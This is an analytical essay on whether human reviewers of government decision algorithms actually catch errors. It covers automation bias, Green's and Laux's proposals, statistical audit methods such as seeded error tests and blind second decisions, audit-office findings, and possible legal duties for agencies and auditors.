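Police officers followed the recommendations of VioGén, Spain's domestic violence tool, in 95% of cases, according to an external audit that the EDPS cites. The EDPS thinks the figure raises doubts about how independent the officers' judgement was, but does not treat it as proof of bias.

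Its advice to employers includes giving reviewers enough time, not punishing them for overrides, and showing them examples of the system's failures during training. Research suggests that experiencing failures during training can reduce automation bias.

The EDPS's most useful suggestion is to presume automation by default. If staff rely heavily on a system's recommendations, the organisation should treat the system as though it were operating alone, while still applying effective oversight. The invented agency would then have to ask whether its tool was accurate enough to send debt letters without a reviewer. If it wasn't, the agency couldn't assume that officials would catch the errors.

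### Green's case against relying on reviewers

Green doubts that human oversight can work as the main protection against bad algorithms, even under better conditions. The 41 documents he surveyed are laws, proposed laws, official guidance and material about risk assessment tools used in American courts and child welfare. Twenty restrict solely automated decisions, 14 emphasise human discretion and seven call for meaningful human involvement. He published the survey in 2022, before the EU finalised the AI Act, but his objections also apply to the newer rules.

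Green first argues that people often can't do what these policies expect of them. Governments can easily avoid restrictions on solely automated decisions by having a person rubber-stamp them, and the restrictions don't affect the many government tools that already leave the final decision to a person. When people have discretion to override a tool, their judgement may be worse than the tool's. Green cites evidence that American judges often override recommendations to release defendants. Police in London made the opposite mistake of trusting a tool too much, and judged matches from a live facial recognition system to be correct at three times the true rate.

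The requirements for meaningful involvement are also hard to satisfy. Green cites several more studies in which explanations increased people's trust in wrong outputs. The EDPS describes an experiment in which 220 clinicians chose antidepressants. Incorrect recommendations with simple explanations made their choices significantly less accurate.

Green's second criticism is that policies requiring a reviewer can make a bad tool seem acceptable. Austria's public employment service praised its algorithm as objective and precise, but when people objected, it called the output merely a "second opinion" for staff to review. Such a policy can let an agency blame the reviewer for the software's mistakes while still taking credit for its successes.

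In Detroit, police arrested a black man because facial recognition software misidentified him. The companies behind the system blamed its users, and the police chief blamed poor investigative work. The chief had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time. The detectives should have investigated properly, but the more serious mistake was to give them a tool that was nearly always wrong.

Green finds a similar problem in *Loomis*, the case in which Wisconsin's supreme court let judges see a defendant's COMPAS risk score but not base a sentence on it. A score can improve sentencing only if it influences the judge, so it serves no purpose if it may only accompany a sentence the judge would have imposed anyway. Green concludes that the court should have examined the tool's quality more closely instead of relying on judges to make up for its faults.

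### How strong the critique is

Green's claim that people can't reliably oversee algorithms is most convincing when the task is to predict human behaviour, as bail judges do. His evidence gives less reason to abandon review where the reviewer can check a fact that the tool got wrong. He briefly acknowledges that call workers in Allegheny County corrected many of their tool's errors.

Requiring a human reviewer can increase errors if it makes a bad tool seem acceptable to an agency that would otherwise have rejected it. Suppose clerks working by hand would get 1,000 of 10,000 debts wrong. A poor tool gets 3,000 wrong, and reviewers catch half of those, leaving 1,500. If the agency would have used the tool anyway, the requirement has prevented 1,500 wrong debts. But if the agency adopted the tool only because it expected reviewers to catch nearly every error, the requirement has led to 500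 more wrong debts than the clerks would have produced. Green's examples show agencies using reviewers to defend their tools, but they don't show how many agencies would otherwise have refused to use them.

Green would still allow human review, but he would make agencies justify each algorithm publicly and support any role for a reviewer with evidence. This is fair, because a government that relies on reviewers to prevent harm should know whether they do.

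### What a person can still contribute

A reviewer can notice unusual facts that nobody programmed the software to recognise. If an agency kept seeing one of these, such as redundancy pay, it could add a rule to the tool. Others are too rare for that, such as an employer paying a year's overdue wages in one month, or someone stealing a claimant's identity. Green replies that if a tool ignores something essential, the agency should change the tool or stop using it. That is right for common problems, but no agency can write a rule for every odd case, and clerks working without a tool would need judgement for those cases too.

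A human reviewer can also listen to the claimant. Green himself cites research in which people found it dehumanising to be evaluated by an algorithm, and the argument that treating someone as an individual requires human judgement in some decisions. But a reviewer who only reads the file doesn't hear the claimant. If the reviewer is there so that claimants can be heard, the rules should let claimants speak to the reviewer before the decision takes effect. None of the requirements in the table above clearly guarantees this.

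Finally, a person can take responsibility for the decision. Many people would rather get an explanation from a named official than from software, and an official who must sign a decision may take more care over it. But it is fair to hold the official responsible only if they had enough power and time to do the job. The EDPS recommends that when a reviewer misses an error, the organisation should investigate the workload, alert design and instructions as well as the reviewer. Otherwise an agency can blame a reviewer who had little time and no authority to change the tool.

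The American legal scholar Cary Coglianese argues in *Administrative Law in the Automated State* (2021) that responsible automation could satisfy the long-standing principles of administrative law. He thinks it might even provide more expert and democratically accountable decisions than officials do, though he warns that an automated government could lack empathy. He has a point, since human officials are also inconsistent and sometimes careless or prejudiced, and requiring a human decision doesn't fix that. But his argument depends on agencies using the software responsibly, and Robodebt showed that software can consistently apply an unlawful formula.

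Coglianese's concern about empathy suggests that officials would spend their time better talking to claimants than confirming what the software has found. At the invented agency, software could compare the records and prepare the figures, and an official could telephone each claimant before sending a debt letter. If each call lasted ten minutes, this would take no longer than the existing review. A claimant who had lost their job that year would probably mention it, and the official could then look for the redundancy payment.

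## How an auditor can tell whether review is real

An agency that wants to show its reviewers do their job will often report their override rate, which is easy to calculate from its decision database. Suppose the invented benefits agency reports that its officials cancelled 300 of last year's 10,000 flags, or 3%. Two very different agencies could report this same rate.

| | Version A | Version B |
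|---|---|---|
| Wrong flags | 1,000 | 100 |
| Wrong flags that officials cancelled | 200 | 90 |
| Correct flags that officials cancelled | 100 | 210 |
| Override rate | 3% | 3% |
| Error detection rate | 20% | 90% |
| Errors left after review | 900 | 220 |

In version A, officials miss most of the tool's mistakes, and 800 people receive a debt they don't owe. In version B, they catch nearly every mistake but cancel so many valid debts that the total number of errors more than doubles. The override rate hides the difference because it adds together two kinds of change that have opposite effects:

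Override rate = (errors fixed + errors introduced) ÷ all cases

Errors after review = tool's errors − errors fixed + errors introduced

The error detection rate is more informative, but it isn't enough either. Version B's officials catch 90% of wrong flags, yet the agency would make fewer mistakes without them, because they also cancel 210 valid debts. Claimants would still want to keep them, because review cuts the number of wrong debts from 100 to 10 and the cancelled debts cost only the agency. On these figures, review does more good than harm if demanding money from someone who doesn't owe it is more than about 2.3 times (210 ÷ 90) as bad as failing to collect a valid debt.

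An auditor therefore needs to know how many errors officials fix and how many they introduce. The database can't supply either number, because it doesn't record which flags were wrong.

### Planting errors with known answers

In a seeded error test, the auditor puts outputs known to be wrong into the queue and counts how many the reviewers catch. Airports test baggage screeners in the same way. Software occasionally adds the image of a weapon to the X-ray of a real bag, then notifies the screener that it was a test.

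At the invented agency, the auditor would start by listing mistakes the tool could plausibly make, such as counting redundancy pay as wages or merging the records of two people with the same name. The auditor would then build a realistic file for each mistake, with payslips, letters and notes of telephone calls, so that anyone who looks can find the right answer. Two experienced caseworkers would review each file separately, in the ten minutes officials normally get. If they can't find the mistake in that time, the file tests the agency's workload rather than its officials' attitude.

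The auditor then adds the files to the ordinary queue over several months. Some should contain correct flags, because otherwise an official could get a perfect score by cancelling anything unusual. The method also works for text written by a language model. The auditor could plant a summary that leaves out a claimant's letter reporting the loss of their job, and see whether the official notices.

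Suppose officials catch 10 of 50 seeded errors. Their detection rate in the test is 20%, but luck affects such a small sample. The Wilson interval is a standard way to calculate a range of plausible true rates:

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) ÷ (1 + z²/n)

Here p is the share caught (0.2), n is the number of seeded errors (50), and z is 1.96 for a 95% interval. The interval is about 11% to 33%, so the auditor can say with some confidence that officials miss most errors of this kind. But if they caught 14 out of 50 the following year, the interval would be 17% to 42%, and the improvement could easily be chance.

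A larger test is more precise, and catching 80 of 400 planted mistakes would narrow the interval to 16–24%. In version B, however, the tool makes only 100 real mistakes a year, so planting 400 more would make wrong flags five times as common. Officials would probably stop trusting the tool, as Bainbridge warned, and the auditor would be measuring people who are more suspicious than usual. A large test would be better spread over several years.

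The results are nearly useless for judging individual officials. If an official catches one of five seeded errors, the confidence interval for their detection rate is 4% to 62%, so they could be careless or fairly good at catching errors.

### Protecting claimants and staff

No real person should receive a planted wrong decision. The claimants in the test files should be invented, and the software should block any letter or debt that an official's "confirm" would normally produce. Auditors should not put a wrong debt on a real claim, even if they plan to correct it later. The letter could frighten someone into paying, and the correction would depend on the process being tested, which may not work.

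Even an invented case can harm people if the work is urgent. A fictional report to a child welfare hotline might send a social worker to an empty address while a real child waits. For such work, an exercise outside the live queue would be safer, though it would show more about what staff can do when they concentrate than about what they do on an ordinary afternoon.

Staff also deserve honesty. The agency can tell them that it runs tests without saying when, and promise to use the results to improve the process rather than to punish people. Some will then check more carefully than usual, which raises their scores, but a bias in a known direction is easier to allow for. If officials who know about the tests still catch only 20% of the errors, their ordinary performance is probably no better, while a score of 90% may overstate it. If the tests never stop, the extra care becomes part of the job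 and claimants benefit.

A more serious problem is that officials may learn to recognise the test files, perhaps because the invented claimants never telephone. The auditor can check this afterwards by mixing test files with real ones and asking officials to pick out the fakes. The auditor should also choose which errors to plant, since an agency that wanted a good score could choose obvious ones.

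### Deciding real cases again

Seeded errors are only as realistic as their writers can make them, so an auditor can also use a blind second decision, which tests review on real claims. The auditor draws a random sample of flags that officials have already dealt with and gives each file to a second official, who sees neither the tool's conclusion nor the first official's decision. The second official should be experienced and have as much time as the file needs. If the two officials disagree, a third person works out who was right.

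When errors are rare, a simple random sample wastes most of this effort. In version B, a sample of 500 flags would include only about five that the tool got wrong. The auditor can do better by sampling cancelled and confirmed flags separately. Suppose the auditor gets second decisions on all 300 cancelled flags and on 500 of the 9,700 confirmed ones.

In version A, the second officials would agree with 200 of the cancellations and find about 41 wrong debts among the 500 confirmed flags. That implies about 795 wrong debts among all 9,700 confirmed flags (41 ÷ 500 × 9,700). The estimated detection rate is 200 ÷ (200 + 795), or 20%, which matches the true rate.

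In version B, they would agree with 90 of the cancellations and most likely find no wrong debts among the 500. Even with a clean sample of that size, up to about 0.6% of confirmed flags, or 58 debts, could plausibly be wrong, so the detection rate could be anywhere from 61% (90 ÷ 148) to 100%. That range is wide, but it easily rules out version A.

At half an hour each, these 800 decisions would take 400 hours, about a quarter of the time the agency spends on the original review. But the agency would find real mistakes it could correct, which it can't do with a seeded error test.

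But the second official may share the first one's misunderstandings. Robodebt officials who followed the same instruction to average annual income would have agreed with each other nearly every time. The auditor should ask an independent lawyer whether the rule is lawful before anyone compares decisions.

### Keeping some cases away from the tool

Neither of these tests would reveal whether a tool has made officials worse at a job they used to do well. In *Algorithmic Accountability in the Administrative State*, Engstrom and Ho (2020) propose a method that could, called prospective benchmarking. When an agency adopts a tool, it has officials decide a random group of cases in the old way, then compares the results with those of cases decided with the tool.

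The US Social Security Administration's Insight system flags possible errors in draft decisions on disability benefits. Engstrom and Ho suggest switching it off for a random set of cases. The choice must be random because offices that volunteer for new software may differ from the rest. The agency had tried to evaluate another innovation, which groups similar cases, by comparing branches that adopted it with branches that refused. The adopters did better, but that may be because they had keener managers.

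Suppose the invented agency's tool alone gets 10% of flags wrong. Officials who see its "overpayment identified" banner end up with 9% wrong, as in version A, while officials who receive similar claims without the banner get 6% wrong. Officials can evidently find many of the mistakes, so the banner must be discouraging them from looking, or from believing what they find. This comparison is about as close as an agency can get to measuring automation bias directly.

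This comparison needs a fair number of cases. With 500 claims in each group, the gap of three percentage points would have a confidence interval from about −0.3 to 6.3, so the gap might be due to chance. With 1,000 in each group, the interval would be roughly 0.7 to 5.3. Someone would also have to establish the correct answer for every claim, perhaps through blind second decisions.

Benchmarking also helps officials keep their skills by having them regularly decide cases themselves, and it lets the agency notice when a model goes out of date because claimants' circumstances have changed. Engstrom and Ho add that it gives the agency a standard to hold a contractor to, even if the contractor won't reveal how its software works.

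Engstrom and Ho acknowledge several weaknesses. Officials who have worked with Insight for years may look only for the kinds of error that it flags, even when it is switched off. Their decisions would then agree with the tool's because using it had narrowed what they look for. They recommend including people who did the job before the tool arrived, but an agency will eventually run out of them. Officials who fear for their jobs might also work unusually hard to outperform the software, while its supporters might hold back. Deciding the cases in teams should make it harder for either group to skew the results.

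People in the comparison group also miss any benefit of the tool. That seems fair while nobody knows whether the tool helps, but it is harder to defend once there is good evidence that it does. Engstrom and Ho do not say how many cases an agency needs or how often it should repeat the exercise.

Their article begins with Sunnyvale, a Californian city famous in the 1990s for measuring its government's performance. When its performance index fell, the city changed the weights, and when that didn't help, it abandoned the overall measure. An agency could do the same with a test of its reviewers. Version B's officials look excellent if only the detection rate counts and terrible if only total errors do, so the agency should publish how it will score the test before it sees the results.

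### Logs and appeals

A log of when officials open documents covers every case and costs little to keep, though it can't show whether their decisions were right. The auditor matches each decision with the log and calculates how often officials opened the payslips before clicking "confirm". If they didn't open them for 7,000 of the 9,700 confirmed flags, they didn't check those 7,000 debts against the payslips. The log can't confirm that they checked the other 2,700, because an official can open a file without reading it.

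Average review times are especially easy to misread. An official who spends one minute on half the flags and 19 minutes on the others will average the ten minutes allowed. This may be sensible if the quick cases are simple, or it may mean that half the claimants get no real review. The auditor should look at a sample of the quickest cases to find out.

Logs are more useful when combined with seeded errors, because they help explain why officials missed the errors. Suppose officials miss 40 of 50, and the log shows that they never opened the payslip in 34 of those 40 cases. Misplaced trust and lack of time are then both plausible explanations. If they had opened the payslip in all 40 cases, the agency should consider whether they were tired, had forgotten the rules, or saw the evidence and deferred to the tool anyway.

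Officials who learn that managers count opened files will open more files, so the log works best if nobody sets targets for it. Written reasons are weaker evidence now that a language model can write them.

Appeals have an advantage over logs because someone reconsiders the case and rules on it, but people choose whether to appeal. In version A, 800 people receive a wrong debt. If 5% of them appeal and win, the agency can report that appeals overturned 40 of the 9,700 debts it sent, or 0.4%, although 8.2% were wrong. If the agency explains the right of appeal more clearly and 20% of them appeal and win, the number overturned rises to 160. The agency will appear to make four times as many mistakes, though its decisions haven't changed.

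The success rate among people who appeal can mislead in the opposite direction, as in the Australian home-care reviews, because people with a bad result have more reason to appeal. Nobody appeals when the agency cancels a debt they owe, so appeals would reveal none of the 210 valid debts that version B's officials cancelled.

Successful appeals are still a good source of ideas for seeded errors, because they show which mistakes really happen. To find out how common those mistakes are, the auditor could take a random sample of people who didn't appeal and check their debts.

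### What audit offices have examined

Auditors often distinguish between a control that exists on paper and one that works in practice. In audits of government algorithms, they have mostly examined the software and the rules around it. None of the main Dutch, Swedish, British or joint European audits appears to have measured how many wrong outputs reviewers catch.

The Netherlands Court of Audit's *Understanding algorithms* (2021) introduced a framework covering governance, data and models, privacy, IT controls and ethics. *An Audit of 9 Algorithms used by the Dutch Government* (2022) applied that framework and found that only three of the nine algorithms met all the basic requirements. Six of the nine organisations didn't know which staff had access to the algorithm and its data. The office responsible for identity documents couldn't verify for itself that its software judged passport photographs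 correctly.

The full report, *Algoritmes getoetst* (2022), explains that the Algemene Rekenkamer (the court's Dutch name) scored each algorithm against the framework's questions. The court also looked closely at the people involved in one case, a risk model for pandemic support payments to businesses, by interviewing staff and reading documents about the process. The model approved low-risk applications automatically, while an official checked the high-risk ones and could ask the business for more information. The auditors learned which applications reached an official, but not whether the official could tell an honest business from a fraudulent one once the model had marked its application as high risk.

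Two years later, the Netherlands Court of Audit's *Focus on AI in central government* (2024) counted 433 AI systems that 70 organisations said they were using or had used. The organisations hadn't weighed the risks of more than half of them, and only 5% appeared in the public register. The court examines three algorithms in each annual audit, according to a junior minister's letter, the Tweede Kamer's *Brief van de Staatssecretaris van Binnenlandse Zaken en Koninkrijksrelaties* (2025). At that rate, examining 433 systems would take more than 140 years, so agencies will have to do most of the testing themselves.

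The court came closer to examining how reviewers behave in May 2026, when it audited a police system called iTrechter. The system searches data from sensors such as number-plate cameras and produces a "hit" when it finds a pattern that matches criminal behaviour. Officers in a motorway patrol team then use their own experience to decide which hits to follow up. The Algemene Rekenkamer's *Verantwoordingsonderzoek JenV* covers 48 risks, most of which the police controlled well or partly. But the police don't track what this team's hits lead to. Nobody can say how many the officers follow up or how many of those produce a result, so an auditor can't calculate even the override rate.

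That audit is also evidence that an agency can have good paperwork and still not know its results. A prosecutor must approve each iTrechter profile before the police use it, and no profile can run for more than a year. These protections are worthwhile, but they apply before an officer sees a hit. In the same round of audits, the Algemene Rekenkamer asked for improvements to the algorithm that Customs uses for export controls (*Verantwoordingsonderzoek Financiën en NS*, 2026).

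In *Automated decision-making in public administration* (2020), the Swedish National Audit Office reported that 13 agencies made 148 million decisions in 2019, of which 121 million were fully automated, none of them using AI. The office examined parental benefit, income tax and learner drivers' permits. It found that automation had made decisions faster and in some ways more equal, but that the agencies did far too little to check whether automated decisions were correct. If one in 1,000 of the fully automated decisions were wrong (an invented figure), there would be 121,000 mistakes a year with no reviewer to notice them.

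The Swedish office judged officials' checks on cases with a high risk of fraud or error to be inadequate, and found that officials didn't always handle equivalent cases in the same way, though these findings don't show what share of errors the officials catch. The office recommended that all three agencies follow up the correctness of their automated decisions, and that the tax agency also monitor the results of its manual checks. An agency could do both by having someone decide a random sample of cases again without seeing the first decision.

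The broadest of these audits is the *Parallel Audit on AI*, published in March 2026 by EUROSAI, the European organisation of audit offices. It has the least information about individual reviewers. Twelve audit offices, coordinated by Israel's, compared how well prepared their governments were for AI, using more than 92 questions on subjects such as strategy, budgets and skills. Many of the results are percentages of very few answers. For example, 17% of responses on how governments handle ethical risks mentioned explicit human oversight of decisions, which is one country out of six. Two of nine countries required developers to check public-sector systems for bias before deployment.

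These answers describe policies, so a country that requires human oversight could still have reviewers who confirm everything. EUROSAI also reports that governments often judge AI projects by their efficiency and don't consistently monitor other results. An agency that measures only the time saved would count a complacent reviewer as a success.

The National Audit Office of Lithuania found in its national audit that most institutions didn't identify AI-related threats or assess their impact. In April 2026, the office's *International audit* (2026) reported that training for Lithuanian public employees was under way, but that the government was still working on most of the measures the office had recommended. Some will take until 2028–2030.

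Britain's National Audit Office has concentrated on bias in DWP's fraud models. According to the trade publication UKAuthority, the office noted in an earlier report on the department's accounts that a caseworker reviews the claims a model flags, and that DWP was analysing the model's fairness every week because of some evidence of bias towards older claimants. DWP could only do limited testing for unfair effects, partly because many claimants don't answer optional questions about themselves. In that report, the office examined the model and its governance, and treated the caseworker's review as a safeguard without reporting how well it worked. Its 2025 report on benefit overpayments updated the number of models in use and in development.

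The National Audit Office also worked with audit offices in Norway, the Netherlands, Finland and Germany on a catalogue of questions for auditing machine learning. According to the catalogue, auditors need to understand the principles of these models, common programming languages and cloud services. Those skills help an auditor find out whether a model is biased. Testing the people who review its output takes other skills, including enough knowledge of casework to write a convincing test file and enough statistics to design an experiment.

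DWP's advances model would be a good place to try this, because the staff's queue already includes control cases. An auditor could sample both flagged and control requests that staff have decided and have experienced caseworkers decide them again. This would show how often staff refuse honest claimants and approve fraudulent ones, and whether they make either mistake more often when the model has flagged the request.

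## What auditing law could require of agencies and of auditors

An auditor could probably start testing DWP's reviewers under existing law if DWP agreed, but would need a legal power to require the tests if DWP refused. Some of the duties that could make such tests routine are already law, others are official guidance, and many are only proposals. They would apply to agencies, which hold the evidence about their tools and staff, and to the oversight bodies that have sometimes accepted an agency's word instead of asking for that evidence.

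### Finding out which tools exist

An auditor can't examine a tool without knowing it exists. In October 2025 the Office of the Australian Information Commissioner (OAIC), which regulates privacy and freedom of information, checked how easily the public could find out whether 23 federal agencies used automated decision-making. Parliament had authorised all 23 to use it, under 64 statutes. According to the OAIC's *Automated decision making and public reporting under the Freedom of Information Act*, staff read each agency's website, AI transparency statement and publication plan, and tried keyword searches.

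Four agencies (17%) disclosed that they used ADM in making decisions. Nine mentioned ADM without confirming that they used it, and ten didn't mention it. None of the agencies had published a policy on it. OAIC concluded from outside sources that two of the 19 agencies that hadn't disclosed using ADM were probably using it.

That leaves 17 agencies whose use of ADM is unknown. OAIC didn't ask them, and they may have nothing to disclose, because an agency permitted to use ADM doesn't necessarily use it. But an auditor relying on public information would have had only six agencies to start with. OAIC also chose not to name the agencies in its results, so claimants can't use the review to learn whether an agency used software to help decide their case.

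Australia's Freedom of Information Act already requires agencies to publish their "operational information", which includes the rules and practices they follow in decisions that affect the public. An agency also can't disadvantage someone by applying an unpublished rule if they could lawfully have avoided the disadvantage had they known the rule. If the invented benefits agency were Australian and hadn't disclosed how its tool treats redundancy pay, a claimant who would otherwise have sent an explanation in time might be able to rely on this protection.

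OAIC considers the use of ADM to be operational information. Its review recommends that agencies say whether they use ADM and under which statute, describe the type of software, list the decisions it affects and publish their policies. These recommendations are guidance, though the commissioner, Elizabeth Tydd, says in OAIC's *Australian Information Commissioner highlights improved transparency and integrity for government agencies* that the law requires this type of information to be public. Australia's Attorney-General's Department (2026) asked OAIC to clarify which steps the law requires and which are best practice. The privacy-policy rules that start in December 2026 are law, but they cover only personal information.

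The department also gave the main argument against detailed disclosure, that publishing algorithms could help fraudsters or raise problems with national security and intellectual property. A two-part register could deal with much of this. The public part would name the tool, the decisions it affects and the reviewer's job. A confidential part for auditors would add the factors the tool uses, the supplier and the latest test results. Claimants would then depend on the auditor to read the confidential part carefully.

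Agencies may also leave tools out of a register, as Dutch agencies have done with nearly all their AI systems. In Britain, the Public Law Project, a legal charity, keeps its own register and has identified at least 55 automated systems in government, according to *The Inscrutable Code?* (Mackenzie-Gray Scott and Edwards, 2025). A law could encourage agencies to register their tools by barring them from using an unregistered tool against anyone. An agency could still use the tool's output to pay a claimant, but not to demand money back.

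### Green's two stages

Green proposes "institutional oversight" as an alternative to relying on reviewers. Before using an algorithm in high-stakes decisions, an agency would have to write a report justifying the tool and any human review. The public or an elected body would then examine the report and decide whether to approve the tool. Green wants to prevent agencies from adopting poor tools on the assumption that their staff will catch the mistakes.

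The report must first show that an algorithm is appropriate for the decision. Green would ban some uses however accurate the software is, and gives facial recognition and predictive policing as examples that many scholars and communities want banned. For other uses, he asks how much discretion the decision needs and how trustworthy the algorithm is. Trustworthiness depends on passing rigorous tests of accuracy and fairness, having code and training data that are open to scrutiny, and being reliable enough for the stakes, not on whether people trust the algorithm.

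If the decision needs little discretion and the algorithm is trustworthy, the algorithm can do most or all of the work. If the decision needs a lot of discretion and the algorithm is untrustworthy, people should decide alone. In the mixed cases, people should decide by default, and the agency should add the algorithm only if research shows that it helps them.

At the invented agency, comparing two earnings figures takes little discretion, but deciding whether to waive a debt because of hardship takes a lot. Under Green's test, these would therefore be separate decisions. The agency might justify automating the comparison, and an official would decide about hardship without a "confirm" button already on the screen.

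The agency must then show that people can work with the tool. Green suggests starting with cheap online experiments on members of the public, to find out what goes wrong when people use the tool and to test remedies. Practitioners would then use the tool in a laboratory. The agency could adopt it only if these experiments suggested that it improved decisions and that people could do the checking expected of them. Until then, everyone should assume that human oversight doesn't work.

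This rule puts the burden of proof in the right place, but the experiments would probably miss the attitudinal problem, because a day in a laboratory is too short for complacency to develop and officials would know that researchers were watching. A tool could pass and still have complacent reviewers a year later. Green partly addresses this by requiring a plan to monitor reviewers after the launch, since judges' use of algorithms has shifted over time. By the time this monitoring starts, though, the agency has paid for the tool and may have reassigned the staff who used to do the work.

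For the second stage, Green borrows from existing American law. Since 2018, city departments in Cambridge, Massachusetts, have needed the council's approval before they use surveillance technology. They must publish a report on the technology's uses and effects, and the council discusses it at an open meeting before voting. At the state and federal levels, Green would extend the "notice-and-comment" procedure for new regulations. Under this procedure, an agency publishes a proposal, takes public comments and explains how the final version responds to them, and courts often check whether it has done so.

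Approval in public would make it harder for leaders to blame junior staff later. Green thinks reviewers should keep some responsibility, but less if nobody could reasonably have expected them to do the job. But an elected body may approve a tool that mostly harms people with little political influence. Australia's ban on changing the home-care algorithm's results was reportedly a budget decision, the kind elected governments make. Notice-and-comment also favours groups that can afford to write detailed comments, and people with disputed benefit debts usually can't.

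### Impact assessments before deployment

Parts of Green's first stage already exist. Several of the policies he surveyed in 2022 required agencies or suppliers to assess an algorithm's accuracy and fairness before using it. He found none that required tests of people and the algorithm working together.

Mackenzie-Gray Scott and Edwards want a similar law in Britain. Government would have to assess each system against equality, human rights and data protection law, either while designing it or before buying it, and couldn't deploy a system that failed. They cite Canada's questionnaire, a Dutch method that maps risks to human rights, and a Council of Europe method that adds consultation, a plan to reduce harm and repeated reviews. They leave open who would run the assessments, but suggest a new AI commission, a parliamentary committee or a forum of existing regulators.

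The main benefit of requiring an assessment is that the agency, which has the documents and the staff, would have to show that its system is lawful. At present, an individual often has to discover the problem and prove that the system is unlawful. An assessment might well have helped with Robodebt, where the method itself was unlawful, provided that the assessors saw the department's legal advice.

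Mackenzie-Gray Scott and Edwards worry that assessments could become a box-ticking exercise that makes an unlawful system look lawful. They note that British law already requires organisations to consult the data protection regulator before some high-risk processing, and that the government has acknowledged that compliance is low. Compliance with a new duty to assess would probably be no better unless somebody checked that the assessments took place and could stop a system that lacked one.

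Legal assessments also wouldn't show whether officials open the payslips. The invented agency's tool could pass an assessment under data protection, equality and human rights law while its reviewers missed 80% of the wrong debts. The assessment would need to include Green's evidence about reviewers.

### Records, regular tests and suspension

Without good records, an auditor can't tell what the official saw or did. An agency should record the tool's output, the official's decision, the reason for it and when the official opened the evidence. The GDPR already requires the organisations it covers to be able to demonstrate compliance, but that general duty doesn't specify such a record. The OAIC's submission, *AGD consultation paper use of automated decision making by government*, lists adequate documentation among the principles of good administrative decision-making. Green would go further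 and require agencies to track overrides, for instance to see whether officials treat racial groups differently.

Staff could reasonably object that such a log lets managers watch them all day. A law could limit the agency to analysing results by team or by tool, which would lose little because the samples for individual officials are usually too small to be useful. But managers would still hold the data and might be tempted to look up a colleague they already disliked.

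Regular tests of the people who check an algorithm would catch a decline in their performance that a test before launch can't. British government guidance from 2021 recommends periodic reviews of algorithms, but these may not test the people who check them. The law could require the agency to run a seeded error test or a blind second decision every year, and allow the auditor to repeat part of it. This would be expensive for small agencies. Those that make similar decisions could share test files and experienced caseworkers, but an agency with unusual work would have to pay for its own.

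The duty to suspend a system is the hardest to design. It is meant to stop agencies from continuing to use a system after they learn that their checks don't work. The Australian government, for example, kept averaging incomes after losing at the tribunal. Mackenzie-Gray Scott and Edwards propose revisiting the impact assessment periodically to decide whether a system should stay in use. An automatic trigger based on test results would be harder to evade, but chance can affect those results.

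Suppose the law suspends a tool if reviewers catch fewer than half of 50 seeded errors. Reviewers who catch 55% of errors on average would fail about one year in five by chance. The law could instead suspend the tool only if the 95% confidence interval lay entirely below 50%, which would mean catching 18 or fewer. Those reviewers would then almost never fail, but reviewers who catch only 40% on average would pass about two times in three. A sensible compromise would be to follow a poor result with a larger test within a few months and suspend the tool if reviewers also did badly on that, though claimants would continue to receive wrong debts in the meantime.

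Suspension can also hurt the people it should protect. If an agency switched off a tool that approves payments, claimants might wait weeks for money. The law could therefore suspend only the tool's unfavourable decisions, letting the agency keep paying people but not demand debts from them. This would cost public money if the tool was approving fraudulent claims.

### Laux's institutionalised distrust

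Green says more about agencies than about their auditors. *Institutionalised distrust and human oversight of artificial intelligence* (Laux, 2023) covers both. Johann Laux starts from the sociologist Piotr Sztompka's argument that people can trust a democracy because its institutions assume that those in power might misuse that power. Elections, courts and the separation of powers build in this distrust. Laux would design human oversight in the same way, by assuming that overseers may lack competence or have the wrong incentives.

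Laux distinguishes overseers by whether they can affect the original decision. The official who reviews a flag can stop a debt letter, while an auditor or appeal body can only correct the decision afterwards. Officials may be too busy to question the tool's output, and auditors may want another contract from the organisation they audit. Laux proposes six principles to address these weaknesses.

The first is justification, which means showing that overseers can do their job. Like Green, Laux wants experiments, and he adds that they should examine overseers' incentives as well as their skill. He warns that these experiments need an agreed measure of success, which is hard to find for decisions about fairness.

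Periodical mandates rotate auditors, which gives them less reason to please the organisation they audit. The drawback is that each new auditor has to learn how the systems work. Laux suggests combining some rotation with a minimum standard of competence.

Collective decisions rely on several people being harder to corrupt or mislead than one. The European Commission's draft of the AI Act required two people to confirm matches made by remote biometric identification, such as facial recognition. Laux points out that two people are almost always too few to gain from pooling their judgements, and recommends a third if the aim is greater accuracy. Groups can also amplify their members' mistakes, and people tend to make less effort when they share a monitoring task, so the reviewers would probably need to record their answers separately before discussing them.

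The principle of limited competence is that no oversight body should have unchecked power. Laux would like several bodies with similar technical skill, so that they can check one another. Justiciability and accountability would let people complain about poor oversight, appeal and perhaps sue. Transparency would require agencies to publish how their oversight works and how well overseers do in tests. Laux thinks this matters partly because people trust an AI system more when they hear that a human is involved, even if that person achieves nothing.

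Laux calls this proposal a scaffolding rather than a finished design. He expects all six principles to improve incentives, but is less sure about competence, which rotation could reduce. He also doesn't say how much distrust is enough. If two colleagues and an appeal body reviewed every decision an official made, the official might reasonably rely on them to find the errors.

### Powers for auditors

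Public auditors already have an international standard for their powers, the Mexico Declaration of 2007. Their professional body adopted its eight principles, which include unrestricted access to information, freedom to publish, follow-up of recommendations, and adequate staff and money. The declaration isn't law, but a country can write its principles into an audit statute.

Fewer than half of the 166 audit institutions surveyed in 2023 reported full access to the information they needed, down from 70% in 2017 (OECD/IDI, *Strengthening the Independence of Supreme Audit Institutions*, 2026). These figures cover all kinds of records. Access to software is probably harder to get, because a contractor may hold the code and claim that it is a trade secret.

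An audit law could give the auditor the same rights against a contractor as against the agency. The EU's Digital Services Act already gives approved independent researchers a similar right against private companies. They can request data from very large online platforms, which must supply it or offer an effective alternative (Terzis, Veale and Gaumann, 2024, *Law and the Emerging Political Economy of Algorithmic Audits*). Contractors might respond to such a law by charging governments more or refusing to bid. An agency that needed a specialised product with only one supplier would have little bargaining power.

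A right to inspect records might not let an auditor test reviewers, because the agency could argue that planting cases in its live queue interferes with its work. The law should therefore explicitly allow auditors to plant test cases, and include safeguards for claimants. The auditor would still need some of the agency's staff to help set up the test, and they might warn their colleagues.

Auditors also need people who can design the test and understand the results. In a 2021 World Bank index that OECD/IDI cite, only 22 of 118 countries fully met the criteria for letting audit institutions control their own staffing. An office that can't decide whom to hire will struggle to compete for data scientists. It could use consultants, but somebody still has to check their work. Deloitte, for example, gave Australia's employment department a report with false citations.

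To avoid a repeat of the Robodebt investigation, the law could require an oversight body to test the agency's most important claim or state in its report that it did not do so. Over time, these statements could become standard wording that nobody reads. Requiring the body to name the claim would help, although investigators could still pick the wrong one.

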